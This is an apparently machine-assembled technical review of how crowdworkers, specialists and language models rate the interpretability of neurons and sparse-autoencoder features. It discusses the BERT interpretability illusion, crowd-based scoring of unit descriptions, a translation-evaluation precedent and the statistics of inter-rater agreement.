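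They are more relevant to studies that ask how coherent or convincing a feature looks, especially if raters also see heatmaps or activation values. An expert might find a list of activations reassuring for the same reason that the students liked the unlabeled numbers. Researchers could test this by having experts and lay people describe the same features with and without the activation values, then checking whether the descriptions predict activations on new inputs.

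### When two researchers see the same pattern

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes the most relevant case of technically trained people being misled about a network's units. The team, which was at Google, looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the final layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Anyone who saw only those sentences would have called it a neuron for song titles.

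But among sentences from Wikipedia, the ones that activated the neuron most described events and began with a date. Among sentences from a collection of novels, they showed characters taking out or handling objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie. The neuron and the model were the same each time.

To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences, each set drawn from one of four collections. Some sets were the top ten sentences for a neuron, some were the top ten for a random direction (a random weighted combination of neurons), and the rest were ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which collection it came from but not whether the sentences were random.

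The annotators were apparently the researchers themselves, since the paper uses the words "We annotated". It identifies six annotators by number and doesn't describe their backgrounds.

| Sentences shown | Number of sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
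| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Some of the patterns the annotators saw were probably imaginary. Individually, they saw a pattern in about a third of the random sets, and they agreed on which sets had one only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of about 0.14). They also differed widely in how readily they saw patterns. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets. A study with a single annotator could therefore report very different results depending on who that person was, even if every candidate was a specialist.

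Requiring two annotators to agree reduces this problem but doesn't remove the illusion. For most neurons, the top sentences did have a pattern in common, and both annotators saw it. It would be a mistake to conclude that the neuron detects that pattern in general, since neurons had on average about 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of the illusion to the way BERT represents sentences. It places similar sentences close together, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The sentences furthest in any direction are therefore often close to each other and tend to share a topic. This also explains why random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did.

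These results cover neurons and random directions in one layer of one older model, not sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features. SAE features may be less prone to the problem because they tend to be less mixed, but the same risk exists whenever raters see only the strongest examples from a single source.

A prediction test can miss the mistake too. Someone who thought that neuron 221 detected questions about songs would probably do well at predicting which other Quora questions activate it strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues likewise took both their reference images and their query images from one dataset, ImageNet. Replacing crowdworkers with experts would not solve this problem. Testing the same raters on images from a different source would show whether their interpretation still applies there.

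## Do untrained raters change which written description wins?

The annotators who misread BERT's neurons saw only the sentences that activated each neuron most strongly. A written description can be tested more strictly. If a unit's description is "lizard", researchers can find every image in a dataset that contains a lizard and check whether they activate the unit. This requires many labels, which crowdworkers can provide cheaply.

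*Beyond Top Activations* (CVPR 2026) used MTurk workers to compare five methods of describing units. A method that picks one concept from a fixed list came first, ahead of two methods that use language models to write descriptions. The workers made many mistakes, but their lack of expertise probably didn't change which method won. An image-recognition model used in the scoring affected the size of the lead much more than the workers' inexperience did.

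### Testing the word "lizard"

In each task, a worker sees a description and 15 images and selects the images that contain the concept. The researchers turn the answers into a label *c* for each image, 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and correlate the labels with the activations *a*:

*r* = average of (*a* − mean of *a*)(*c* − mean of *c*) / (SD of *a* × SD of *c*)

A correlation of 1 means that the description predicts the activations perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help.

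Most earlier crowd studies of descriptions showed workers only the images that activated a unit most strongly and asked whether the description fit them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) prove in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that this measures only recall, the share of strongly activating images that contain the concept. It doesn't measure precision, which is the share of images containing the concept that activate the unit. Nor does it measure intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of images that both contain the concept and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

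| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't be used to distinguish "pet" from "animal", because every image that activates the unit shows an animal. A worker who sees only those images can't discover that bears don't activate the unit, however much the worker knows about animals or networks.

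Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests for scoring methods. In the first, they randomly deleted half of a unit's correct positive labels to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the second, they added wrong positive labels until the number of positive labels doubled, to imitate a description that is too broad. A good score should fall in both cases. Only five of 18 scoring methods, including correlation and IoU, passed both tests. When the researchers added wrong labels, correlation fell for 99.9% of units, while recall fell for none.

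The two-photograph task from the 2023 study of nine image networks has a similar weakness. Oikarinen and colleagues treat its score as roughly an AUC, the chance of ranking a random image that activates the unit strongly above a random one that activates it weakly. When they added wrong labels, AUC fell for only 59% of units. Someone who thinks a dog unit detects animals in general will still choose the dog if the other photograph shows a car.

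The researchers also scored right and wrong descriptions of units whose function they already knew, such as those in a network's output layer. On average, correlation was best at separating right from wrong descriptions, while recall was among the weaker methods. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* likewise reports that looking only at extreme activations misses valuable information.

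### Choosing 180 images out of 50,000

The CVPR study used ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 images. The researchers had 1,000 descriptions to test. One answer about one image cost $0.004, including MTurk's fee, so three answers about every image would have cost $600 for each description of a unit.

A small random sample doesn't solve the problem, because it may contain no lizards at all. The researchers instead used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text matches an image, to find the most informative images. The procedure has three steps:

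1. SigLIP estimates how likely each image is to contain the concept.
2. A program draws images at random, favoring those where this estimate and the unit's activation both differ strongly from their averages. It makes 20% of the draws without any preference.
3. When the researchers calculate the correlation, they give less weight to the images that the program was more likely to draw. An image with 50 times the usual chance of selection counts one-fiftieth as much.

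The third step, reweighting, is essential. Some earlier studies of language models skipped it and calculated correlations from a sample of half top-activating inputs and half random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation calculated this way no longer passes their test for descriptions that are too broad.

*Beyond Top Activations* reports that choosing images this way reduces the number needed by a factor of about 13. The benefit depends on how well SigLIP recognizes the concept. In a simulation with 180 images and no labeling mistakes, the average error in the correlation fell from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP recognized almost perfectly. For concepts that it recognized little better than chance, the error was about 27% with either sampling method. The procedure therefore helps very little with specialized concepts that both the workers and SigLIP have trouble recognizing.

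### How far to trust a "yes"

The researchers estimate that MTurk workers gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time when asked whether a concept was present. The workers were all experienced and based in the United States, each with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%.

A 23% error rate is a serious problem when a concept is rare. Suppose lizards appear in 1% of the 50,000 images, or 500 of them. One worker who looked at every image would correctly select 385 of the lizard images but also 11,385 images without a lizard, so a "yes" would be right only about 3% of the time.

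Asking several workers about each image helps if they make their mistakes independently. The table shows how often an image contains a lizard when all of them say "yes". The last column gives the same figures for more accurate workers.

| Workers who all say "yes" | Each wrong 23% of the time | Each wrong 13% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3% | 6% |
| Two | 10% | 31% |
| Three | 27% | 75% |

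These percentages come from Bayes' rule, which the researchers also use to combine answers. They start with the odds that an image contains the concept. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by (1 − *η*)/*η*, where *η* is the error rate, and each "no" divides them by the same number. With *η* = 0.23, that number is about 3.3. The odds of a lizard start at 1 to 99, and three "yes" answers raise them to about 38 to 99, or 27%.

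The starting odds strongly affect the result. One version of the method uses the same odds for every image. In the researchers' preferred version, the SigLIP model sets them for each image, so the result combines the workers' answers with SigLIP's estimate. If an image starts at 50%, three "yes" answers raise the probability to 97%. If it starts at 90% and two of the three workers say "no", the probability is still 73%, so SigLIP's estimate outweighs the majority's answer.

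Combining answers this way reduces the number of ratings needed by a factor of about 3. Together with the choice of images, it makes a study about 40 times cheaper, which cut the cost of testing 1,000 descriptions from roughly $90,000 to $2,160.

### When workers make the same mistake

The calculation assumes that one worker's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. That is reasonable for slips of attention but not for gaps in knowledge. Many people would mistake a salamander for a lizard, so asking more workers won't fix that error.

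Suppose that 495 of the 50,000 images show salamanders and that everyone mistakes them for lizards. However many workers vote, they will label 995 images as lizards, and only about half of those will contain one. A unit that responds only to lizards would have a correlation of 0.71 with these labels instead of 1. A unit that responds to both animals would get a perfect score for the description "lizard", even though that description is wrong. Shared mistakes can therefore raise the score of a bad description as well as lower the score of a good one.

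Workers may have made some of the same mistakes. To check their method against known answers, the researchers had nine workers judge each of 600 images for ten units, using ImageNet's labels as the truth. The researchers preferred classes that seemed fairly unambiguous. If every answer had an independent 23% chance of being wrong, two workers would agree on about 65% of images, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, could be at most 0.29. The workers' kappa was higher, at 0.395.

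One explanation for the extra agreement is that certain images misled many workers at once. Another is that some ImageNet labels are wrong, as the researchers acknowledge, so workers who agreed with each other may have been right. Workers may also have made one kind of mistake much more often than the other, for example by selecting too many images.

The researchers tried a model in which some images are harder than others, but it did slightly worse than the simple model. They suggest that even nine answers may be too few to estimate the difficulty of a single image.

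Three of the authors also judged images for these ten units, and their kappa was 0.774. If their mistakes were independent, that implies an error rate of at most about 6%, far below the crowd's. The difference probably has little to do with knowledge of neural networks, because the task was to recognize things in photographs, which mostly takes care and some familiarity with those things.

### Which descriptions won

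The main study covered 100 randomly chosen units from a late layer of each of two networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. For every description, three workers judged each of 180 images. The researchers had chosen the five methods because they did best in an automated comparison:

- **Linear Explanations** picks the concept whose presence best predicts the unit's activations over their whole range. It uses SigLIP to judge which images contain each concept. The method can combine several concepts, but the researchers limited it to one.
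- **CLIP-Dissect** also picks from a list, using CLIP to find the concept that best matches the pattern of activations.
- **INVERT** uses labeled images and picks the label that the unit detects best.
- **DnD** has a language model write a description based on strongly activating images.
- **MAIA** is an agent built on a language model, which runs its own experiments on a unit before describing it.

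The table gives the average correlation for each method. "SigLIP alone" is the automated comparison, in which SigLIP rather than people judged the images. "Workers" uses the same starting odds for every image, and "Both" uses SigLIP's odds as the starting odds.

| Method | ResNet-50: SigLIP alone | Workers | Both | ViT-B/16: SigLIP alone | Workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.297 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
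| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.185 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.134 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.153 | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.105 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.150 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. By the workers' answers alone, it was significantly better than INVERT, DnD and MAIA on both networks, but not significantly better than CLIP-Dissect (*p* = .06 for ResNet-50 and .43 for ViT-B/16).

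The order below first place is less certain. The workers' scores have standard errors of about 0.01, so CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and DnD were practically tied on ResNet-50. The workers' answers therefore support the claim that one label-picking method beat both language-model methods, but not the claim that simple labels always beat written descriptions.

Setting the starting odds with SigLIP considerably increased the winner's lead. On ViT-B/16, Linear Explanations led CLIP-Dissect by 0.008 with the workers' answers alone and by 0.088 with SigLIP included. Linear Explanations had used SigLIP to choose its concepts, so SigLIP's predictions of which images contain them would naturally favor it.

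The methods rank in a similar order in the automated and human results, which the researchers take as a sign that automated scoring is reliable. But the results agree partly because both depend on SigLIP, which helped select the images, set the starting odds and produced the automated scores. The automated scorer was also the same version of SigLIP that Linear Explanations had used. Replacing the SigLIP that set the odds with the newer SigLIP 2 gave very similar results, but the two models are too closely related for this to be an independent check.

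A variant of Linear Explanations that learned from labeled data instead of SigLIP came second in the automated comparison on ViT-B/16. On ResNet-50, it scored 0.179, slightly below CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. The crowd study didn't include this variant, so it is unclear how workers would have ranked it.

The workers may have added little beyond what SigLIP provided. In the test on ten units, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 worker answers per description, more than the 540 the main study collected. But that test used ImageNet classes, which SigLIP recognizes well. Human answers may add much more for less familiar concepts.

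### Could a lack of knowledge have decided the ranking?

The researchers concede that because their workers were not experts, the study might favor simple descriptions over complex ones that require domain knowledge. They suggest that comparing more complex descriptions may require experts in the subject of the images, such as zoologists.

Such a bias could reverse a ranking. Suppose workers are wrong 13% of the time about an easy label and 23% of the time about a difficult description, and both concepts appear in 1% of images. After a majority vote of three workers, the measured correlation is about 39% of its true value for the easy label and 21% for the difficult description. A difficult description with a true correlation of 1 would then score 0.21, below the 0.24 scored by an easy label with a true correlation of 0.6.

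If this had happened in the study, switching from SigLIP's judgments to the workers' should have lowered the scores of DnD and MAIA more than those of the other methods. On ResNet-50, it lowered them less. DnD and MAIA kept 66% and 63% of their automated scores, compared with 52% to 54% for the three methods that pick labels. On ViT-B/16, DnD again kept the most, at 66%. MAIA kept only 37%, but Linear Explanations kept less, at 34%.

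There is no sign that the workers penalized language-model descriptions more than SigLIP did. But the comparison can't rule out a bias that people and SigLIP share, since an elaborate description may also be harder for an image model to apply than a single word.

Short labels can also be hard to apply. One concept in the workers' tasks was "ground beetle", and the instructions told workers to look up unfamiliar terms with a tool such as an image search. The generated description "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" requires no knowledge of zoology, but people may disagree about what counts as vibrant. MAIA sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which even an expert couldn't match to a photograph. Problems like these probably contributed to the workers' low agreement in the main study, where kappa was 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B/16.

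The researchers instead attribute the ranking to how the methods work. Linear Explanations is the only one of the five designed to fit the full range of activations. DnD and MAIA concentrate on the strongest activators, so their descriptions tend to be too specific and miss images that activate the unit moderately. The quality of those descriptions also varies more from unit to unit. If the researchers are right, experts would have ranked the methods similarly, because an overly narrow description gets a low correlation even when every label is correct.

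A further test without human raters supports this explanation. For each class in three other image datasets, the researchers found the ResNet-50 unit whose description was closest in meaning to the class name, then measured how well that unit recognized the class. Linear Explanations found the best units on average for all three datasets, though it beat CLIP-Dissect by only 0.001 on one of them. DnD came last on two. The test does favor short labels in one respect, because class names are also short.

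Two other features of the study limit what it can show about language models. DnD used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and MAIA used a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Current models are far more capable and might write better descriptions. Members of the team had also developed Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect, which ranked first and second in the workers' results, but they had helped develop DnD too, and it did much worse.

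### When expertise did change the ranking

The worry about untrained raters has a precedent in machine translation, where researchers had long relied partly on crowdworkers to compare systems. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) asked professional translators to reassess ten sets of translations from English into German and ten from Chinese into English. For each language pair, the ten sets included human translations and the output of machine systems from a 2020 competition.

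The professionals' detailed error counts hardly agreed with the competition's original German ranking, and correlated negatively with the Chinese one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. The original German raters were a mix of researchers and translators, not crowdworkers. The original Chinese raters were crowdworkers, but they compared each translation with a human translation instead of the Chinese text. The professionals also marked individual errors, while the original raters gave overall scores.

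Freitag and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which crowdworkers and professionals rated the same translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. The table gives average ratings for some of the translations, with their ranks among the ten in brackets.

| Translation | Crowdworkers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, human paraphrase | 5.04 (5th) | 4.32 (3rd) |
| English–German, best machine system | 5.11 (3rd) | 3.95 (4th) |
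| Chinese–English, second human translation | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) |
| Chinese–English, machine system THUNLP | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) |

The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation in both languages, but the crowdworkers did not. For German, the two groups ordered only 3 of the 45 pairs differently. For Chinese, the crowdworkers reversed the order of 17 of the 44 pairs that the professionals separated.

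Many of the Chinese reversals mean little. The professionals saw hardly any difference between most of the eight machine systems, whose average ratings ranged only from 3.89 to 4.03. The crowd's averages were also less precise, because each passage got only one crowd rating but three professional ratings. The disagreement about the human translations matters more, because the professionals saw a clear difference there. They rated both at least 0.26 points above the best machine system, while the crowd put one of them below five machine systems.

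The German paraphrase is the closest parallel to a complex description. Its writers reworded an existing translation as much as possible. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because those are easier to rate. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes an earlier comparison across 11 languages in which crowdworkers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did. The suggested reason is that people without knowledge of translation may not notice subtle differences between versions.

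The analogy is limited because the two groups of raters do different jobs. The translation raters judged quality directly, so a rater who missed errors gave a bad translation a high score. Workers who test a unit's description only say whether a concept is present. If they are too generous, they select images that don't activate the unit, and the description usually loses points.

Professional translators are experts in what they were rating, but a machine-learning engineer may know no more about beetles than a crowdworker does. The precedent therefore supports having a zoologist check animal descriptions more than it supports having an engineer do it. The three authors' labels for the ten test units can't show whether experts would rank the five competing methods differently, because the descriptions for those units were ImageNet classes, not the methods' output.

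## Who rates sparse-autoencoder features, and does it matter?

In the translation studies, professionals saw a clear difference that crowdworkers missed. It is hard to tell whether the same happens with sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features, because each study tends to use only one kind of rater. A paper's own author, campus recruits and SAE researchers have rated features of language models, and a large online group has rated similar features of an image network. None of these studies gave the same SAE features to both crowdworkers and experts.

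The author and the online group both found learned features easier to understand than neurons, so the finding probably doesn't depend on one specialist's enthusiasm. Finer judgments are less secure, because SAE researchers often disagreed about why a description failed or how a feature's inputs relate to its outputs.

### From one author to a crowd

The best-known early result comes from a single rater, an author on the Bricken et al. paper, who scored 162 features and neurons and rated the SAE features far higher than the neurons. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary for general readers, presents the work as evidence that there are better units of analysis than neurons.

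Because the same person scored both kinds of unit, a rater's overall generosity or strictness can't produce such a gap, but a preference for the typical look of SAE features could. The annotator didn't know which kind he was scoring, but someone who has worked with SAEs may recognize an SAE feature by how few words activate it. Asking him to guess the source of each item would have shown how well the blinding worked.

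*Local vs distributed representations* (2024) contrasts this single rater with its own 560 recruits from Prolific. The study used images instead of text, and it learned its features with a method called CRAFT instead of an SAE. CRAFT approximates a table of activations **A**, with one row per image, as a product of two smaller tables:

**A** ≈ **UW**

Each row of **W** is a learned direction, and each row of **U** lists how strongly one image activates those directions. No entry can be negative, which tends to make most entries zero or close to it. A few of the directions then add up to the original activations, much as in an SAE.

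The researchers started with 80 neurons from 43 layers of the image network ResNet-50. For each neuron, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most strongly, ran CRAFT on them, and kept the direction that was most often strongest. Each participant then judged either 40 neurons or 40 learned directions in the original two-photograph task.

Participants did significantly better with the learned directions in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. In the second experiment, the researchers looked for weakly activating images from the same classes as the strongly activating ones, or from related classes, to make it harder to answer by elimination. Participants still did better with the learned directions, although the researchers considered this control only partly successful. The third experiment added feature visualizations and gave the same result.

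The first experiment had about 69 people per group. If their scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, it could reliably detect a gap of about 4 points. If the benefit of learned directions also varied between units, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the gap would have to be about 6 points to be reliably detected. The experiment was therefore large enough to find a moderate advantage, but the laboratory comparison of ten experts with thirteen lay people was not.

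To be included, participants had to get at least five of nine practice trials and four of five catch trials right. Only about 9% of people clicking at random would meet both requirements. The researchers analyzed data from 393 of the 560 recruits (70%). Removing people who struggled could have raised the scores in both groups, but it probably didn't create the gap between them. If neurons are harder, the rules probably removed more of the people who saw neurons, which would make the remaining groups more alike.

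The way the researchers chose the directions is a bigger concern. Suppose the images that activate a neuron most strongly show cat faces and the fronts of cars. CRAFT will probably find one direction for the cats and another for the cars, and the researchers keep whichever is more common. The top images for that direction will almost inevitably look more alike than the neuron's. CRAFT is designed to separate the cats from the cars, so this is not a flaw in the method. But participants saw one favorably selected direction per neuron, and a random sample of directions might have produced less consistent images.

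*Local vs distributed representations* describes its scores as a measure of how visually coherent a set of images is, and only a loose stand-in for understanding. It also reports a supporting result that doesn't depend on raters. In most layers, switching off a learned direction lowered the network's score for the correct class more than switching off a neuron did.

The author-rater and the crowd therefore agree about which kind of unit is easier to understand, even though their evaluations differ in almost every other way, including the type of network, the method of learning features and the task. This agreement suggests that the ranking is robust, but it can't show that a crowd would have given the language-model features the same scores as the author did.

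### High agreement, shared mistakes

Later studies of language models mostly measured how clear one SAE's features are, or whether a description is right. Paulo and Belrose scored 65% on their own intruder test, which implies that they saw a pattern in about 56% of the trials if they guessed on the rest. Only the two of them took the test, and because they built it, they may be better than newcomers at spotting a passage that doesn't belong.

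*C²R* relied on lay annotators. The paper proposes a way of training SAEs that discourages them from spreading one concept over several features. To compare SAEs, the researchers used a language model, GPT-5-mini, as the judge, and they hired three people on a university campus to check it. For each of 30 features, an annotator did the following:

1. read 15 passages that activated the feature, with the activating words highlighted;
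2. wrote a description of at most 30 words;
3. read 15 new passages and picked the ones that should activate the feature.

Each annotator made 450 predictions, and on average 97.3% of them matched GPT-5-mini's. The three individual figures were 97.8%, 96.7% and 97.6%.

The 97.3% figure measures how often the annotators gave the same yes-or-no answer as the model, not how often they were right. In a larger sample of features from the same two kinds of SAE, GPT-5-mini's predictions were right about 92% of the time. If the 30 features were typical, the model was wrong on about 8% of passages, and since the annotators disagreed with it on less than 3%, they must have made the same mistake on at least 5%.

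Shared mistakes are not surprising, because the annotators and the model learned about each feature from the same 15 passages. In one example from the paper, a feature's strongest passages all mention round or circular things, and a test passage mentions the eleventh round of a competition. A person and a language model may well make the same choice about that passage, and the examples don't show whether the choice is correct.

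GPT-5-mini's scores for whole features matched the annotators' less closely, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.86 with individual annotators. Most features probably scored near the maximum, so one or two different answers could change their ranking. The model is therefore a safer substitute for these annotators when judging a single passage than when deciding which of two fairly clear features is clearer.

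The same caution applies to comparing SAEs. Four of the five training methods scored between 91.2% and 92.4%, a range of 1.2 points. For a single SAE with 128 sampled features, the standard error from chance alone is at least 0.6 points. The researchers claim only that their method leaves interpretability about the same.

### What two specialists agreed on

The two SAE researchers in *From Input to Output* had a different job. The paper introduces a program that uses a language model to write three descriptions of an SAE feature: what activates it, which words become more likely when someone amplifies it, and how the two are connected. One feature responds to text about tourism and makes words like "Malibu" and "Kauai" more likely. Its third description is that it connects tourism with specific destinations.

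The two researchers each rated how plausible this connection was for 40 features on a scale from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a pass. They agreed on whether a feature passed in 37 of the 40 cases (92.5%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.826. The published figures imply that both researchers put 26 features on one side of the pass mark and 11 on the other, and disagreed on 3.

With only 40 features, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between about 80% and 97%. The researchers also chose the sample to include features with low, middle and high automatic scores. Raters usually agree about very good and very bad cases, so they might agree less often on a random sample with more features near the pass mark.

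Even perfect agreement would not show that the verdicts are correct. If both researchers accepted every connection that sounded sensible, they would always agree, even if 30% of those connections were false. Two people with similar training who read the same evidence are especially likely to make the same error, just as several workers can all mistake a salamander for a lizard. To check correctness, the raters would have to predict something they haven't seen, such as which words become more likely when the feature is amplified in a new sentence.

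The two specialists agreed less when they had to name the kind of connection. They chose from three labels: "equivalent" when the input and output express the same concept, "shift" when they express different but related concepts, and "break" when no link is apparent. They chose the same label for 70% of the features, with a kappa of 0.576.

Together, these two numbers imply that the agreement expected by chance was about 29%. It would have been at least 33% if both had used the three labels in the same proportions, so their proportions must have differed. This suggests that they disagreed because they drew the boundaries between the labels in different places.

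The paper's examples show how this could happen. A feature that responds to construction materials and promotes words like "mortar" and "limestone" counts as equivalent, while one that responds to trucks and promotes "freight" and "loading" counts as a shift. A reasonable person could put either feature in the other category.

This disagreement affects one of the paper's main results, that 70.7% of 215 features have outputs that are not equivalent to their inputs. A language model sorted the features, and the authors reviewed the results. Since two specialists disagree on almost a third of the labels, a different reviewer might have produced a noticeably different percentage.

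### Three researchers look for faults

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, asked three interpretability researchers to diagnose what was wrong with features and their descriptions. The descriptions came from three language models. Each researcher worked for about two hours with an interface that showed the passages, the descriptions and several automatic scores, and sorted features into five categories:

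- the description fits;
- it misses a surface pattern, such as a shared part of a word;
- it misses the context, such as the topic or tone;
- the feature itself has no coherent pattern;
- two features divide one concept in an arbitrary way.

The researchers labeled 88, 85 and 106 features by hand. A classifier then extended each person's labels to all 16,384 features of the SAE.

Agreement between pairs of researchers ranged from a kappa of 0.481 to 0.663. These values are rough because the interface showed each researcher a different selection of features. The published totals imply that the three pairs had only 16, 18 and 25 features in common, so each kappa has a standard error of very roughly 0.15. The researchers disagreed mostly about strictness, with one accepting a description where another saw no coherent pattern.

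Kim and colleagues also compared the labels with a reference set of 233 features. A language model and one of the paper's authors first labeled these separately, and the author then settled the final labels with the model's reasons at hand. The comparison uses a score called macro-F1. For each category, it combines the share of the category's features that a person found (recall) with the share of the person's labels in that category that were right (precision):

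F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers' own labels scored 0.60, 0.65 and 0.63. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the reference set reflects the author's reading of the categories, so a score of 0.63 is another measure of how far specialists agree, not of accuracy.

When the classifier's labels were included, each researcher scored only about 0.4. Combining all three raised the score to 0.62, mainly because together they had labeled all 233 features by hand. Replacing the classifier's labels with human ones produced a net gain of 158 correct labels, while majority voting, which let the researchers correct each other, added only 9.

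### What could expertise add?

The pattern in a set of text passages may be much harder to spot than the dogs in a set of photographs, and some features in these studies suggest where special knowledge would help. One feature in *From Input to Output* responds most strongly to "endforeach", a keyword that a programmer would recognize as the end of a loop. Another responds to Italian words such as "nel", "nella" and "nei", which all combine "in" with "the". A rater who knows neither programming nor Italian might miss both patterns.

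Knowing about tokens should also help, since a feature may respond to a piece of a word that means nothing by itself. One of the researchers in *DECODE* compared a feature that activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", with another that activated only on "state". Both had accurate descriptions, but the comparison showed that the division between them was arbitrary. SAE researchers know this kind of fault well, but someone who had never heard of it would have little reason to look for it.

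These examples make it plausible that experts have an advantage, but don't demonstrate it. The three researchers had a 30-minute tutorial on the categories, and the interface put similar features next to each other. Lay participants with the same help might also have noticed the missing word, but Kim and colleagues did not test less experienced users.

Expertise also has limits. One of the three researchers remarked that surface patterns were easier to overlook than patterns of meaning. Another read the summaries of the machine-written descriptions before the passages, and later reversed three labels because of this. The two who started with the passages didn't have this problem. With only three people, the evidence about reading order is anecdotal, but it shows that experience in interpretability doesn't protect everyone from being misled by a suggestive description.

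Specialists may also expect features to be meaningful. Someone who has spent years studying SAEs has seen many good features, and may keep looking for a pattern where a newcomer would give up. That could make experts more perceptive or more credulous. Technically trained annotators in the BERT study found patterns in random sentences, which shows that such people can be credulous, but the study had no lay group for comparison.

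*DECODE* suggests the opposite tendency. Kim and colleagues compared the researchers with simple rules based on automatic scores. The rules identified only 10% of the features without a coherent pattern, and accepted descriptions for 58% of these features. The researchers, with the classifier's help, identified between 67% and 87%. They were also stricter, and did not accept 25% to 45% of the descriptions that the reference set accepted. After the classifier had extended their labels, all three researchers had between 43% and 47% of the SAE's features labeled "no coherent pattern".

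Kim and colleagues had asked them to look for failures, which may explain some of this strictness. Researchers who rate their own new SAE are in a different position, as are participants told that there is a pattern to find. Such instructions could easily have a larger effect than knowing how an SAE works, but these studies did not vary the instructions.

The five clinicians in *Explanations that Transfer* did well with medical passages, but the researchers had drawn the features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores. The result shows that clinicians can use descriptions of such features. Because the study had no lay group, it doesn't show whether people without medical training could use them too.

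### Language models as a third kind of rater

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually leave most of the rating to language models and check a small sample by hand. What that check can show depends on who does it. The table compares the agreement rates from *C²R* and *From Input to Output*.

| Who was compared | Judgment | Features | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini and three campus annotators | Does this passage activate the feature? | 30 | 97.3% |
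| DeepSeek-V4-Pro and each SAE researcher | Is the connection plausible? | 40 | 95.0% and 92.5% |
| The two SAE researchers | Is the connection plausible? | 40 | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol | Is the connection plausible? | 250 | 80.4% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the two SAE researchers about as often as they agreed with each other. On the full scale from 1 to 5, its rank correlations with them were slightly lower, at 0.81 and 0.78, compared with 0.87 between the researchers.

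The last row is less reassuring, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol gave different verdicts on almost one feature in five. The researchers had GPT-5.6-Sol judge the descriptions again because DeepSeek-V4-Pro had also written them and might have favored its own work. The different samples may explain some of the disagreement, since the 40 features were deliberately chosen to include both good and bad cases. Still, the result suggests that the 95.0% and 92.5% would not hold for all 250 features or for every capable model.

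Checking a model against one group of people doesn't show that it agrees with another. If experts and lay participants would give different answers, a model that matches the campus annotators must sometimes contradict the experts. Comparing *C²R* with *From Input to Output* can't show whether the two groups disagree, because the papers used different features and asked different questions.

Some studies use no human raters. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) tested SAEs that need less storage because each feature uses only a few of the model's activation values. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, rated 25 features from each design for coherence on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which design a feature came from. The standard SAE averaged 3.59, a moderately compressed one 3.72 and the most compressed one 2.83.

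The two models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74, so they were fairly consistent, but as with two specialists, agreement does not show that they were right. If the published margins are standard errors, the difference of 0.13 between the standard and the moderately compressed SAE has a standard error of about 0.27, so the ratings are compatible with a moderate advantage for either. The drop for the most compressed design is about 2.6 standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance, but only human raters could show whether people also find those features harder to understand.
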